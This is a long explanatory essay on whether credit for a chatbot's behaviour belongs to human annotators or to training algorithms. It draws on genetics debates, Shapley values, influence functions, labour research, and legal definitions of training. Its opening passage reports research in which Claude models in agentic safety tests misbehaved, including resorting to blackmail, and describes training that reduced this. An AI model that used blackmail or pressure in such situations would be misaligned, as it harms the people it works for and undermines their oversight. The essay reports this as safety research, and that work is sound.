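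The researchers concluded that Claude 4's safety training had worked well for chatbots but did not carry over reliably to agents. Most of the training data was ordinary RLHF data from chats, with no examples of a model using software tools. In unfamiliar situations, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about badly behaved AIs.

To fix this, they first tried supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of the AI behaving well in situations that closely resembled the tests. Language models, not annotators, wrote these examples. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three of the tests after different kinds of training.

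| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| AI behaves well in similar dilemmas and reasons about its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The AI refrained from misbehaving in both of the first two sets of similar dilemmas, so the large difference between them came from the reasoning it gave. The advice examples were less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI had no actions to take. Yet they worked as well as 28 times as much text about similar dilemmas and produced the best overall result on a broader set of safety tests. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never resorted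 to blackmail but misbehaved more often than later models in situations very different from those dilemmas.

The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, misbehaviour rose to 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

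Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some of these methods work so well, and they ran most of their experiments on older or smaller Claude models. But their results suggest a limit to what a model can learn from comparisons, since only a demonstration or a document can include the reasons for a choice.

The researchers also took ordinary chat prompts for reinforcement learning and added descriptions of software tools and more varied background instructions. The users' requests stayed the same and the model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the agent tests improved faster than with the original prompts.

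## Whether credit can be divided between annotators and algorithm

The claim that most of what a chatbot learns comes from its annotators has several possible meanings, so an experiment could not settle it as stated. If it is about the amount of information, it is false for InstructGPT, because the contractors' rankings take up less than a millionth of the space of the model's parameters. It might also mean that the chatbot would be much worse with worse labels, that annotators did most of the work, or that they deserve most of the proceeds. The claim about worse labels is about causes, and geneticists have long argued over a similar one.

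### Why interacting causes have no fixed shares

The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006) that we can say how much of a trait, such as a person's height, comes from genes and how much from the environment only if the causes work independently. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, you can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But when one man lays all the bricks and his partner only mixes mortar, comparing the amounts of brick and mortar makes no sense as a measure of who built how much.

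Labels and algorithms are more like mortar and bricks. Suppose four chatbots take the same test, with these invented scores:

| | Weak algorithm | Strong algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Poor labels | 10 | 12 |
| Good labels | 15 | 60 |

A company that starts with poor labels and a weak algorithm can gain 50 points by improving both. If it improves the labels first, they add 5 points and the algorithm then adds 45, so the annotators seem to account for a tenth of the gain. If it improves the algorithm first, that adds 2 points and the labels then add 48, or 96% of the gain. The separate effects of the two improvements total only 7 points, and the company gains the other 43 only by making both.

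Geneticists usually avoid this problem by studying differences between individuals. The analysis of variance splits the variation in a population into parts for genes, environment and their interaction. Lewontin objected that the result holds only for that population. The invented scores in the table above show why, if we suppose that many companies have chatbots with these scores and that label quality is unrelated to algorithm quality.

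| Companies | Variation due to labels | Due to algorithm | Due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half have good labels, half have a strong algorithm | 41% | 32% | 27% |
| Half have good labels, 90% have a strong algorithm | 84% | 9% | 7% |
| 90% have good labels, half have a strong algorithm | 12% | 80% | 8% |

Labels have the same effects in every row. They account for most of the variation in the second row only because nearly all the companies there have a strong algorithm. Lewontin also pointed out that removing one source of variation can increase the total variation. If every company in the first row adopted the strong algorithm, the variance of their scores would rise from 429 to 576, because the quality of the labels would affect the scores more.

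Lewontin thought that scientists should instead study the norm of reaction, which lists the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. The table of four scores is a small example. It shows that better labels add 48 points for a company with a strong algorithm and 5 points for a company without one, but it can't show what percentage of a chatbot's ability comes from labels in general.

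The one exception would be if better labels added the same number of points whatever the algorithm. The order of the improvements would then make no difference, and each would have a fixed effect. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010), gives an example from physics in which causes can be divided. Physicists can say whether a particle accelerates more because of gravity or because of electricity, since one law gives the gravitational force and another gives the electrical force. Training has no such laws, since labels produce no score without an optimiser, and an optimiser needs something to learn from. Even if the effects of improvements were additive, they would not show how much of the first chatbot's 10 points came from its poor labels and how much from its weak algorithm.

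Some philosophers think Lewontin went too far. Neven Sesardic has defended using variation to study genetic causes, and Oftedal's *Heritability and Genetic Causation* (2005) attributes much of the dispute to different concepts of genetic causation. Northcott's *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) reports wide agreement that neither genes nor environment deserves special credit for a trait in one individual, although one of them may well cause more of the variation in a population. Northcott argues that the analysis of variance is a poor way to measure even that. A claim about one chatbot resembles a claim about one individual, and these writers disagree least about claims of that kind.

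### Averaging over orders

If the shares depend on the order, one solution is to average over all possible orders. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members. If *v* is the score, the Shapley value of the labels is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{labels}) - v(\text{neither})\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{algorithm})\big].$$

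In the example, the annotators get half of 5 plus half of 48, or 26.5 points. The algorithm gets half of 2 plus half of 45, or 23.5 points. The two values add up to the full gain of 50.

Shapley proved that only the Shapley value meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total, contributors with identical effects must get equal shares, a contributor who never adds anything must get nothing, and when two games are combined, each contributor's share must be the sum of its shares in the two. These conditions are reasonable for dividing money, but they don't describe how training works. The method gives each factor the points it adds alone plus half of the 43 that require both, but no measurement shows that those 43 belong equally to labels and algorithm.

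The result also depends on the starting point. If the comparison starts from no labels instead of poor ones, and the score without labels is 0 under either algorithm, the labels get 37.5 of the 60 points and the algorithm gets 22.5. If the comparison also starts from no algorithm, each gets 30, however good either one is.

The labels' share of the credit even depends on how many contributors are counted, though the four chatbots' scores stay the same. Suppose the strong algorithm combines a better optimiser with more computing power, and neither has any effect without the other. Counting them as separate contributors reduces the labels' share of the 50-point gain from 26.5 points to 19.3. If the algorithm is instead counted as one contributor and the labels are split into demonstrations and comparisons that only work together, the labels' combined share rises to 33.7 points.

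### Experiments that vary one part at a time

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran the closest real equivalent of the invented example. They started with Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning, and varied the preference data, the learning algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used during reinforcement learning. The algorithms were DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The table shows the average score on 11 tests after each successive change.

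| Version | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 56.8 | – |
| DPO on UltraFeedback, the best dataset | 61.0 | +4.2 |
| PPO instead of DPO | 62.2 | +1.2 |
| Reward model with 70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion | 62.8 | +0.6 |
| More prompts about mathematics and code | 62.4 | −0.4 |

The first gain of 4.2 points isn't due to the labels alone, because it is the difference between preference training and no preference training. But when the researchers kept DPO and changed only the dataset, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. On the five datasets they tested with both algorithms, PPO beat DPO by only 0.7 points on average. They concluded that the quality of the preference data mattered most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts.

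The ranking can differ for individual skills. The larger reward model raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 53% to 58%, although it barely changed the overall average. When the researchers also drew the prompts from that test's training questions, accuracy reached 62%. None of the 14 datasets changed the model's factual knowledge by more than a point.

Because Ivison and colleagues used both DPO and PPO on the same datasets, one can calculate Shapley values from their results. The next table shows the gains from replacing another dataset with UltraFeedback and from replacing DPO with PPO.

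| Dataset replaced | Score | Gain from data (with DPO / with PPO) | Gain from PPO (before / after changing data) | Shapley values (data / algorithm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Average | 3.2 / 4.3 | 0.1 / 1.2 | 3.75 / 0.65 |
| Chatbot Arena | Average | 6.3 / 6.3 | 1.2 / 1.2 | 6.3 / 1.2 |
| Nectar | Coding | 6.9 / 2.1 | 6.6 / 1.8 | 4.5 / 4.2 |

The effects in the Chatbot Arena row are exactly additive, so the order of the changes makes no difference and the data clearly contributed more. In the coding row, either change alone achieves most of the improvement, and the credit is almost equal. Lewontin warned that studies covering a narrow range of conditions tend to underestimate interaction. The range here was narrow, because DPO and PPO are both effective algorithms and none of the datasets had labels as bad as the random ones in Zhang and colleagues' photograph experiment.

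The importance of data in this study is also weak evidence about annotators' contribution, because GPT-4, not people, rated the answers in UltraFeedback. The best human-labelled dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, gave an average score of 58.1 with about 159,000 comparisons. HelpSteer, also human-labelled, gave 58.0 with only about 9,000. Its annotators rated several qualities of each answer separately, which the researchers think works better than giving a single overall rating. For UltraFeedback, replacing GPT-4's overall score with the average of its separate ratings raised the result from 60.3 to 61.0.

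Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's own examples for failing to separate effects from the measurable factors behind them. Crediting a higher score to "better data" can cause the same confusion. UltraFeedback differs from HH-RLHF in its prompts, answers, judge and rating method, and the higher score doesn't show which of these was responsible. People may also contribute prompts but not labels. In the RLHF stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly described language model, the developers took only the prompts from HH-RLHF, not the annotators' choices, and used a publicly available reward model for all the rewards.

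In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues trained models on five datasets, using DPO each time. A dataset of programming comparisons raised a Llama model's average score by only 0.1 points but a Qwen model's by 1.6, so the value of labels depends on the starting model as well as the algorithm. *Aligning to What?* (2025) found that changing the dataset had hardly any effect on Llama 3, but it measured the average reward of the model's answers, not its performance on a range of tasks.

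In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) tested eight algorithms on Qwen models of four sizes. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 54.4% of a set of school mathematics problems after supervised fine-tuning and 38.7% after SimPO, an offline preference method. The 7-billion-parameter model did better with SimPO, solving 85.8% compared with 76.4% after supervised fine-tuning. Lewontin shows similar reversals in fruit flies, where some genetic types survive better than others at one temperature and worse at another. Among five algorithms tested on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best and worst differed by 19.3 points on the school problems but only 0.54 on harder competition problems.

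Li concludes that model size matters most, at about 50 points, while changes to the loss function matter by about 1 point. Much of the 50-point difference comes from how the answers were formatted. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under strict formatting rules and 62.9% when a program searched its text more leniently for the answer. The preference data came from models, so the study doesn't measure what annotators contribute.

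Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, used human comparisons in more than 3,500 training runs with 17 algorithms. DPO was among the best and PPO was not, which seems to contradict Ivison and colleagues. But their version of DPO used new preferences collected during training, while Ivison and colleagues' version used a fixed set. Their model was also much smaller, with 2 billion parameters. Results for an algorithm therefore don't transfer easily between studies, even when both use the same name for it.

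### Tracing the effect of individual labels

Comparing datasets doesn't show which labels made the difference. The most direct test would be to remove one label and retrain the model, but doing this for 100,000 labels would require 100,000 training runs. An influence function instead estimates each label's effect from a single trained model by calculating how the model would change if that label counted slightly more in the loss.

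Suppose a model consists of one number, fitted by squared error to the ratings 6, 6, 7, 7 and 9. The best fit is their average, 7. A rating's influence on this number is the rating minus 7, so the 9 has an influence of 2 and each 7 has none. To estimate the effect of removing the 9, we divide its influence by the number of ratings and reverse the sign, which gives a fall of 0.4, to 6.6. The model would actually fall to 6.5, because the estimate assumes a small change to the data and removing one of five ratings is a large one.

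For a reward model, researchers usually want to know how a label affects the loss on a separate set of trusted comparisons. The influence of label *i* on that loss is

$$I_i = -\,\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i.$$

Here ∇ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> is the gradient of the label's own loss. *H*, the Hessian, measures the curvature of the loss on all the training data, which affects how far the parameters would move in response. ∇*L*<sub>trusted</sub> shows how that movement would change the loss on the trusted comparisons. A positive result means the label makes the reward model worse at predicting them.

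Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied this method to 15,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons. They reversed some of the labels to simulate annotators who favour long answers (6.56% of labels) or flattering ones (4.17%), then ranked all the labels by influence. When one reversed label and one untouched label were picked at random, the reversed one ranked as more harmful 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. Guessing would give 50%, and other methods of scoring the labels reached about 60%.

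The researchers also looked for mistakes in the original labels. Of the 100 that appeared most harmful, human reviewers considered 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 too close to call. In a random sample of 100, they considered 13 wrong. The method is therefore useful for finding labels to check, but deleting everything it flags would also remove many correct ones.

Influence is always measured against a set of trusted comparisons, so whoever chooses that set decides what counts as a good contribution. Min and colleagues deliberately chose comparisons in which the better answer was short, so an annotator's preference for long answers counted as harmful. When they used trusted comparisons from a different dataset, the 80% figure fell to 62%.

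The calculation is also approximate. The researchers trained 42 million of the reward model's parameters, which makes the full Hessian far too large to work with, so they used a shortcut and compressed the gradients. The error may grow with model size, and checking it against an exact calculation is infeasible for large language models. The estimates cover only the reward model, so they don't show how a label affected the chatbot.

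Influence functions can also undervalue labels that overlap. Suppose two annotators supply the same useful label, and either copy alone would raise a model's score from 50 to 80. Removing one copy changes nothing, so each appears worthless, although removing both would lower the score by 30 points. *Data Shapley* (2019), by Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou, instead averages a label's effect over many possible datasets, which gives each copy 15 points. An exact calculation for 15,000 labels would cover 2<sup>15,000</sup> datasets, so programs have to estimate the average from a sample. Annotators can also gain credit under this method by duplicating labels. If one of the two submits the label twice, each of the three copies gets 10 points, and that annotator's total rises from 15 to 20.

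Labels differ in value, even if their exact values are uncertain. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) selected the 10% of prompts on which a model's possible answers differed most clearly in quality. Training on the human-labelled pairs for those prompts gave a win rate of 37.0% on a standard chatbot test, against at most 36.5% with the full dataset. The difference is small, but the result suggests that the other 90% of the labels added little or nothing. Annotators who received the less useful prompts may have worked just as carefully as the others.

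### Labour and computation

Some writers see AI as mainly a product of human labour. The sociologist Antonio Casilli argues in *Waiting for Robots*, first published in French in 2019, that automation depends on a great deal of hidden work, including small paid tasks and the everyday activity of internet users. His claim is mainly about effort. A chatbot could need thousands of workers even if each label barely changed it, so a low influence score would not refute him.

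The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli argues in *The Eye of the Master* (2023) that machines have long imitated the way people organise their work, and that AI continues this by automating knowledge that workers and societies developed together. On this account, the people who matter include everyone whose writing a model learns from. Experiments that remove annotators therefore don't test his argument, because a base model has still learned from human text.

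In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods which use growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in researchers' knowledge, in fields including chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He criticises researchers who design their own understanding of a problem into a program, but a program that learns from annotators is a different case. The network that transformed computer vision in 2012 used a general learning method, but it learned from photographs that people had labelled.

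David Silver and Sutton go further in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that progress from human data is slowing and that future systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. If a person rates plans before anyone has tried them, the system can't learn to prefer a better plan when the rater doesn't recognise its merits. Silver and Sutton would still use some human feedback, such as someone reporting whether they enjoyed a cake after eating it. Their claim is about what would most improve future systems, so it could be right even if today's chatbots depend heavily on annotators.

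Credit is no easier to divide between algorithms and computing power. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested improvements in pretraining algorithms since 2012. Multiplying the improvements' separate effects suggested a 21.7-fold gain in training efficiency, but the measured gain from combining them was 7.9-fold. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, also had a larger advantage over an older design with more computation. The researchers conclude that progress can look exponential compared with one earlier algorithm and nonexistent compared with another.

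Economists who regard data as labour care more about who should be paid. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Leonard Goff and colleagues argue that technology companies treat people's data as a free resource when they should treat it as work. A common economic standard is to pay each contributor what would be lost without them. In the invented example, going back to poor labels would lose 48 points and going back to the weak algorithm would lose 45. Paying for both by this standard would require 93 points, but the total gain is only 50.

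The same standard gives an individual annotator almost no credit, because a model trained on a million labels would hardly change if it lost one. Together, the annotators could still withhold labels essential to training, which is one reason Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues suggest that people who supply data should organise and bargain collectively. The pay they could negotiate would depend partly on whether the company could replace them with AI feedback.

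Shapley values would keep the shares of credit from adding up to more than the total, but choosing them would be a judgement about fairness and wouldn't show how much each contributor caused. People also deserve things for reasons other than their effect on the result. In Lewontin's example, the man who mixes the mortar has earned a day's wages even though nobody can say how much of the wall is due to him. An annotator's claim to pay or recognition can likewise rest on hours worked, skill or the employer's promises, without anyone having to calculate how many points the labels added.

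## What companies, workers and laws call training

When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT in November 2022, it used forms of the word "train" for both its engineers' work and its annotators' work. OpenAI (2022) wrote, "We trained an initial model using supervised fine-tuning", and credited the example conversations to "human AI trainers". The engineers ran the program that fitted the model's parameters, using text the trainers wrote. The trainers played both the user and the assistant, and they could consult suggestions from a model, so some of the wording may not have been their own.

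The trainers also chatted with the model. OpenAI picked one of the model's messages at random, generated several alternatives and had the trainers rank them. It used the rankings for RLHF and repeated the process several times. In later rounds, trainers may have been talking to a chatbot that their rankings had already changed. That would make their job more like an animal trainer's than the work behind InstructGPT was.

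OpenAI traced some of ChatGPT's faults to these labels. The chatbot was long-winded partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. Demonstrations caused another problem, because the best answer depends on what the model has learned, but annotators write from their own knowledge. If an annotator gives the population of a small town in an answer, a model that never learned the figure may learn to make up such figures. Unlike a schoolteacher, who can first find out what a pupil knows, an annotator usually can't check what the model has learned before writing a demonstration.

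Google describes similar work differently. In 2025, the Guardian reported on thousands of contractors who rate and correct answers from Google's chatbot Gemini. Tangermann, in *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army*, quotes Google's reply that its quality raters help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". An earlier Google statement, quoted in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, was almost the same but mentioned only algorithms. In the trade press, Schwartz (2026) sees little difference between the two companies' workers, writing in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* that OpenAI "does the same thing" as Google.

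### Ratings used only for evaluation

Two annotators can do identical work while only one of them produces training data. A training label is used to compute a loss, and the optimiser changes the model's parameters in response. Engineers compare an evaluation label with the output of a finished model, and the optimiser never uses it.

In the tree example, two updates brought the parameter *w* to 2.75. Suppose an annotator now counts the rings of a second tree, which has a 40-centimetre trunk, and finds that it is 120 years old. The model predicts 110 years. If the engineer only records the error of 10 years, *w* stays at 2.75. But suppose the engineer has also fitted another version, with a *w* of 2.9, which predicts 116 years, and releases that version because its prediction is closer. The evaluation label has then affected which model was released without contributing to any gradient.

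Companies can do the same with chatbots. If engineers build 16 versions and release the one that raters like best, the choice conveys at most 4 bits of information about the raters' preferences. If the versions' quality follows a bell curve and the ratings are accurate, the winner will be about 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical version on average. Engineers who start the next round from the winner are running a slow search with the raters' scores as the reward. Low ratings can also lead them to drop a dataset or change the strength of the KL penalty.

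Google's statement could therefore be true even if raters had a large influence on Gemini, because it rules out only a direct effect. It also covers only the work of quality raters, and some contractors described doing more than measuring. One told the Guardian about editing an answer on chemotherapy for bladder cancer, and a model could learn to imitate a corrected answer. The Nation (2025) reported that workers at GlobalLogic, one of Google's contractors, were assigned to support engineers on projects including Gemini. The workers may not know whether their work was used to train the model. A GlobalLogic rater quoted by Tangermann had "no idea where it was going, how it was being used".

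### Workers who say they train AI

The journalists interviewed by the Reuters Institute used "training" for several different jobs. Darius Osborne labelled AI-generated videos for Meta by whether they met quality standards, and compared AI to a car and people to its fuel. Bisma Farooq's tasks for Invisible Technologies included anonymising images and identifying languages. Bettina Blass spent a year and a half with a German start-up, writing instructions for an AI tool that turns press releases into news articles.

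Blass spoke of having to "teach the tool" that news stories put the most important facts first. Written instructions like these can change a model's output a great deal without changing its parameters. If the start-up deleted the instructions, the model would write as it did before. Blass supplied no labels, but arguably had more control over the tool's behaviour than most annotators have over a chatbot's.

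OpenAI's projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors working as annotators, according to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). The contractors may not use AI for the work, and those who check other people's submissions may not even use Grammarly or machine translation. Two contractors told Cox that people had lost their jobs for breaking the rule. Mercor, a company that hires some of these workers, said it removes anyone it catches.

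A company pays annotators for judgements that its models can't already predict, and it can get a model's opinion far more cheaply without a contractor. If an annotator asks ChatGPT which of two ChatGPT answers is better and submits the reply, the company probably learns little from the label that it could not have found out by itself. The rule is therefore compatible with developers' own use of AI feedback, which is often deliberate, and with OpenAI's decision to give its trainers model-written suggestions in 2022.

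Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one, but doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of others were rating too. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose annotators prefer one answer to another 80% of the time, and one in a hundred of them always reverses their real choice. The recorded preference falls to 79.4%, and the reward gap under the Bradley–Terry formula falls from 1.39 to 1.35. The effect would be much larger if many annotators did the same, or if the saboteur supplied most of the labels for a particular language or subject.

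Some workers reject the word "training". Brad Salomons, who did part-time annotation for half a year, writes in *training day* (2026) that the image of an instructor tutoring an AI in history and literature is "so far from the truth as to be laughable". Salomons mainly objects that "training" and "learning" make the mass copying of human writing sound like education. Salomons compares a model to a big, complex database and building the model to converting files into a new format.

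Salomons is right that most annotation doesn't resemble tutoring. The database comparison is less convincing. Models can reproduce some of their training text, as Qwen did with leaked mathematics problems, but they also answer questions that appear nowhere in it, which file conversion would not explain. Salomons also treats the terminology as marketing and says the companies call the work "annotation". Some do, but OpenAI called its annotators trainers, and engineers use "training" for fitting parameters even when no annotator is involved. The legal question about copying doesn't depend on the word, because developers have copied the text whatever they call the next step.

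Other workers describe their work as making AI. Kirn Gill II, who rates search results for Google products through the contractor Telus, told the American union CWA that low-paid people are "out there making" AI systems worth billions or trillions of dollars. Gill was complaining about pay and treatment, not about how Google uses the ratings.

### The Kenyan toxicity labels

Workers in Kenya labelled text for a tool that detects toxic content, though popular accounts say they trained ChatGPT to be less toxic. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) gives enough detail to identify this tool as the model fitted to their labels. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, an outsourcing company, where about three dozen workers in three teams labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI confirmed that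 they had contributed to the tool, which it later built into ChatGPT.

The labels therefore fitted the parameters of a detector, a classifier like the one for cats, dogs and foxes, and did not directly fit the language model that writes ChatGPT's answers. When a detector blocks an answer, the language model's parameters stay the same, so the model is just as likely to write that answer again. OpenAI did not name the tool in its statement. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a moderation system developed at OpenAI to recognise sexual, hateful and violent content, among other categories, and the tool may be related to that system.

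The labels could also affect a language model indirectly. OpenAI told Perrigo that the work had helped it to remove toxic text from training datasets, and removing examples changes what a model learns. But there was little time for this to affect the pretraining of the first ChatGPT, because Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022 and the model that ChatGPT was built on had finished training early that year. The labels could more easily have affected later models.

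The workers didn't have the final say on what counted as toxic. One of them was unsure whether to label a story as sexual violence, because a character was forced at first but later seemed to consent. She asked OpenAI's researchers, but the document Perrigo saw contains no reply.

The work was just as harmful to the people who did it whether the labels trained the detector or the language model. All four employees Perrigo interviewed said it had mentally scarred them. The labellers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama disputed the pay figures and said workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour. It cancelled the contracts eight months early.

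### Definitions in law

The European Union's AI Act uses "training" in the engineers' sense. Article 3(29) defines training data as data used for training an AI system "through fitting its learnable parameters". Article 10 lists annotation and labelling among "data-preparation processing operations", alongside cleaning and updating. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but both provisions keep their original wording, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

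The Act has separate terms for data used in evaluation. Developers use validation data to evaluate a trained system and to tune "its non-learnable parameters and its learning process", such as the learning rate. They use testing data for an independent check of the system before it goes on the market. If Google's engineers use raters' scores to decide how to build the next version of Gemini, the scores work much like validation data.

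For high-risk systems, such as some used in recruitment or education, the company must manage the quality of all three kinds of data, including labels used only for evaluation. The data must be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. This duty has yet to take effect for many systems. According to Tech Jack Solutions, which described the amendments before their adoption, the deadline for high-risk uses such as employment and education moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

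California's AB 2013 defines training more broadly, to include testing, validating and fine-tuning. The 2024 law requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, and for labelled datasets the summary must describe the types of labels. The table applies the wording of both laws to the cases above.

| Human contribution | Parameters it fits | Training data under the AI Act | Covered by California's definition |
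|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations for ChatGPT | The language model's | Yes | Yes |
| Rankings for ChatGPT | A reward model's | Probably | Yes |
| Kenyan toxicity labels | The detector's | Yes, if the detector is part of the system | Arguably |
| Ratings used only for evaluation | None | No, validation or testing data | Yes |

The second row is uncertain because the AI Act refers to fitting the parameters of the AI system, and a reward model usually isn't part of the product. If a company used the same rankings for DPO, it would be fitting the language model directly, and the doubt would disappear. It would be strange for a legal duty to depend on that choice, so a court would probably count the rankings as training data either way. In the third row, the Act's definition refers to a system, not a single model, so the Kenyan labels can be training data for ChatGPT as a product without being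 training data for its language model.

The AI Act also measures training by the amount of computation. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties for its developer. Recital 111, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, includes the computation used for pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models take the same approach.

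Human labelling adds nothing to this total, because an annotator's work involves no operations by a computer. A company that replaced its annotators with a model would add to its total only slightly. A model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion operations for each token, so processing a million comparisons of 1,000 tokens each would take about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.002% of the threshold.

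### Promises not to train on users' data

King, Klyman and colleagues point out in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that developers are eager for new training data. Users' chats are an obvious source, but many users want to keep them out of training. OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, updated on 18 May 2026, lets users choose whether the company may use their content to "improve and train our models".

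The choice covers only the use of content for training. OpenAI lists other purposes separately, including research, developing new features and monitoring for misuse. It also gives outside service providers access to personal data so that they can do work on its instructions. People may therefore still read a chat that OpenAI has promised not to train on.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT users' prompts, summarise what they think each user wants, then rate and critique several possible replies. Their instructions include making ChatGPT less sycophantic. They don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier chats, which may include where the user lives. OpenAI told Cox that a program first removes personal information from the chats, but acknowledged that the program can miss some. Anthropic confirmed that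 it also uses human review to improve its models.

Suppose a user asks for a condolence letter and has opted out of training. The company could involve a contractor in three ways, and the promise would have a different effect on each:

- A contractor ranks several replies, and the company fits a reward model to the ranking. The loss includes the user's prompt, so this is training on the user's data even though the contractor supplied the label. The promise should rule it out.
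- A contractor rates the replies only to compare two versions of the chatbot. No parameters are fitted to the chat, so a narrowly worded promise would allow this, although a stranger has read about the death and the rating may affect which version the company releases.
- A contractor notices that the letters sound too cheerful and writes a new example about an invented colleague. The company trains on that example. None of the user's words reach the model, but the model has still learned something because a person read the chat.

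The words "we do not train on your data" could permit any of these cases, though Cox does not report that OpenAI treats opted-out chats in any of these ways. To rule out the second and third, a company would have to promise to limit who can read a chat and for what purpose.

OpenAI reserves the right to use de-identified information for research and to improve its services. If a user has allowed training, deleting a chat later doesn't delete data that the company has already de-identified and separated from the account. OpenAI doesn't use Temporary Chats, which stay out of the user's history, to improve its models. It deletes them automatically within 30 days, unless it has to keep them longer for safety or legal reasons.
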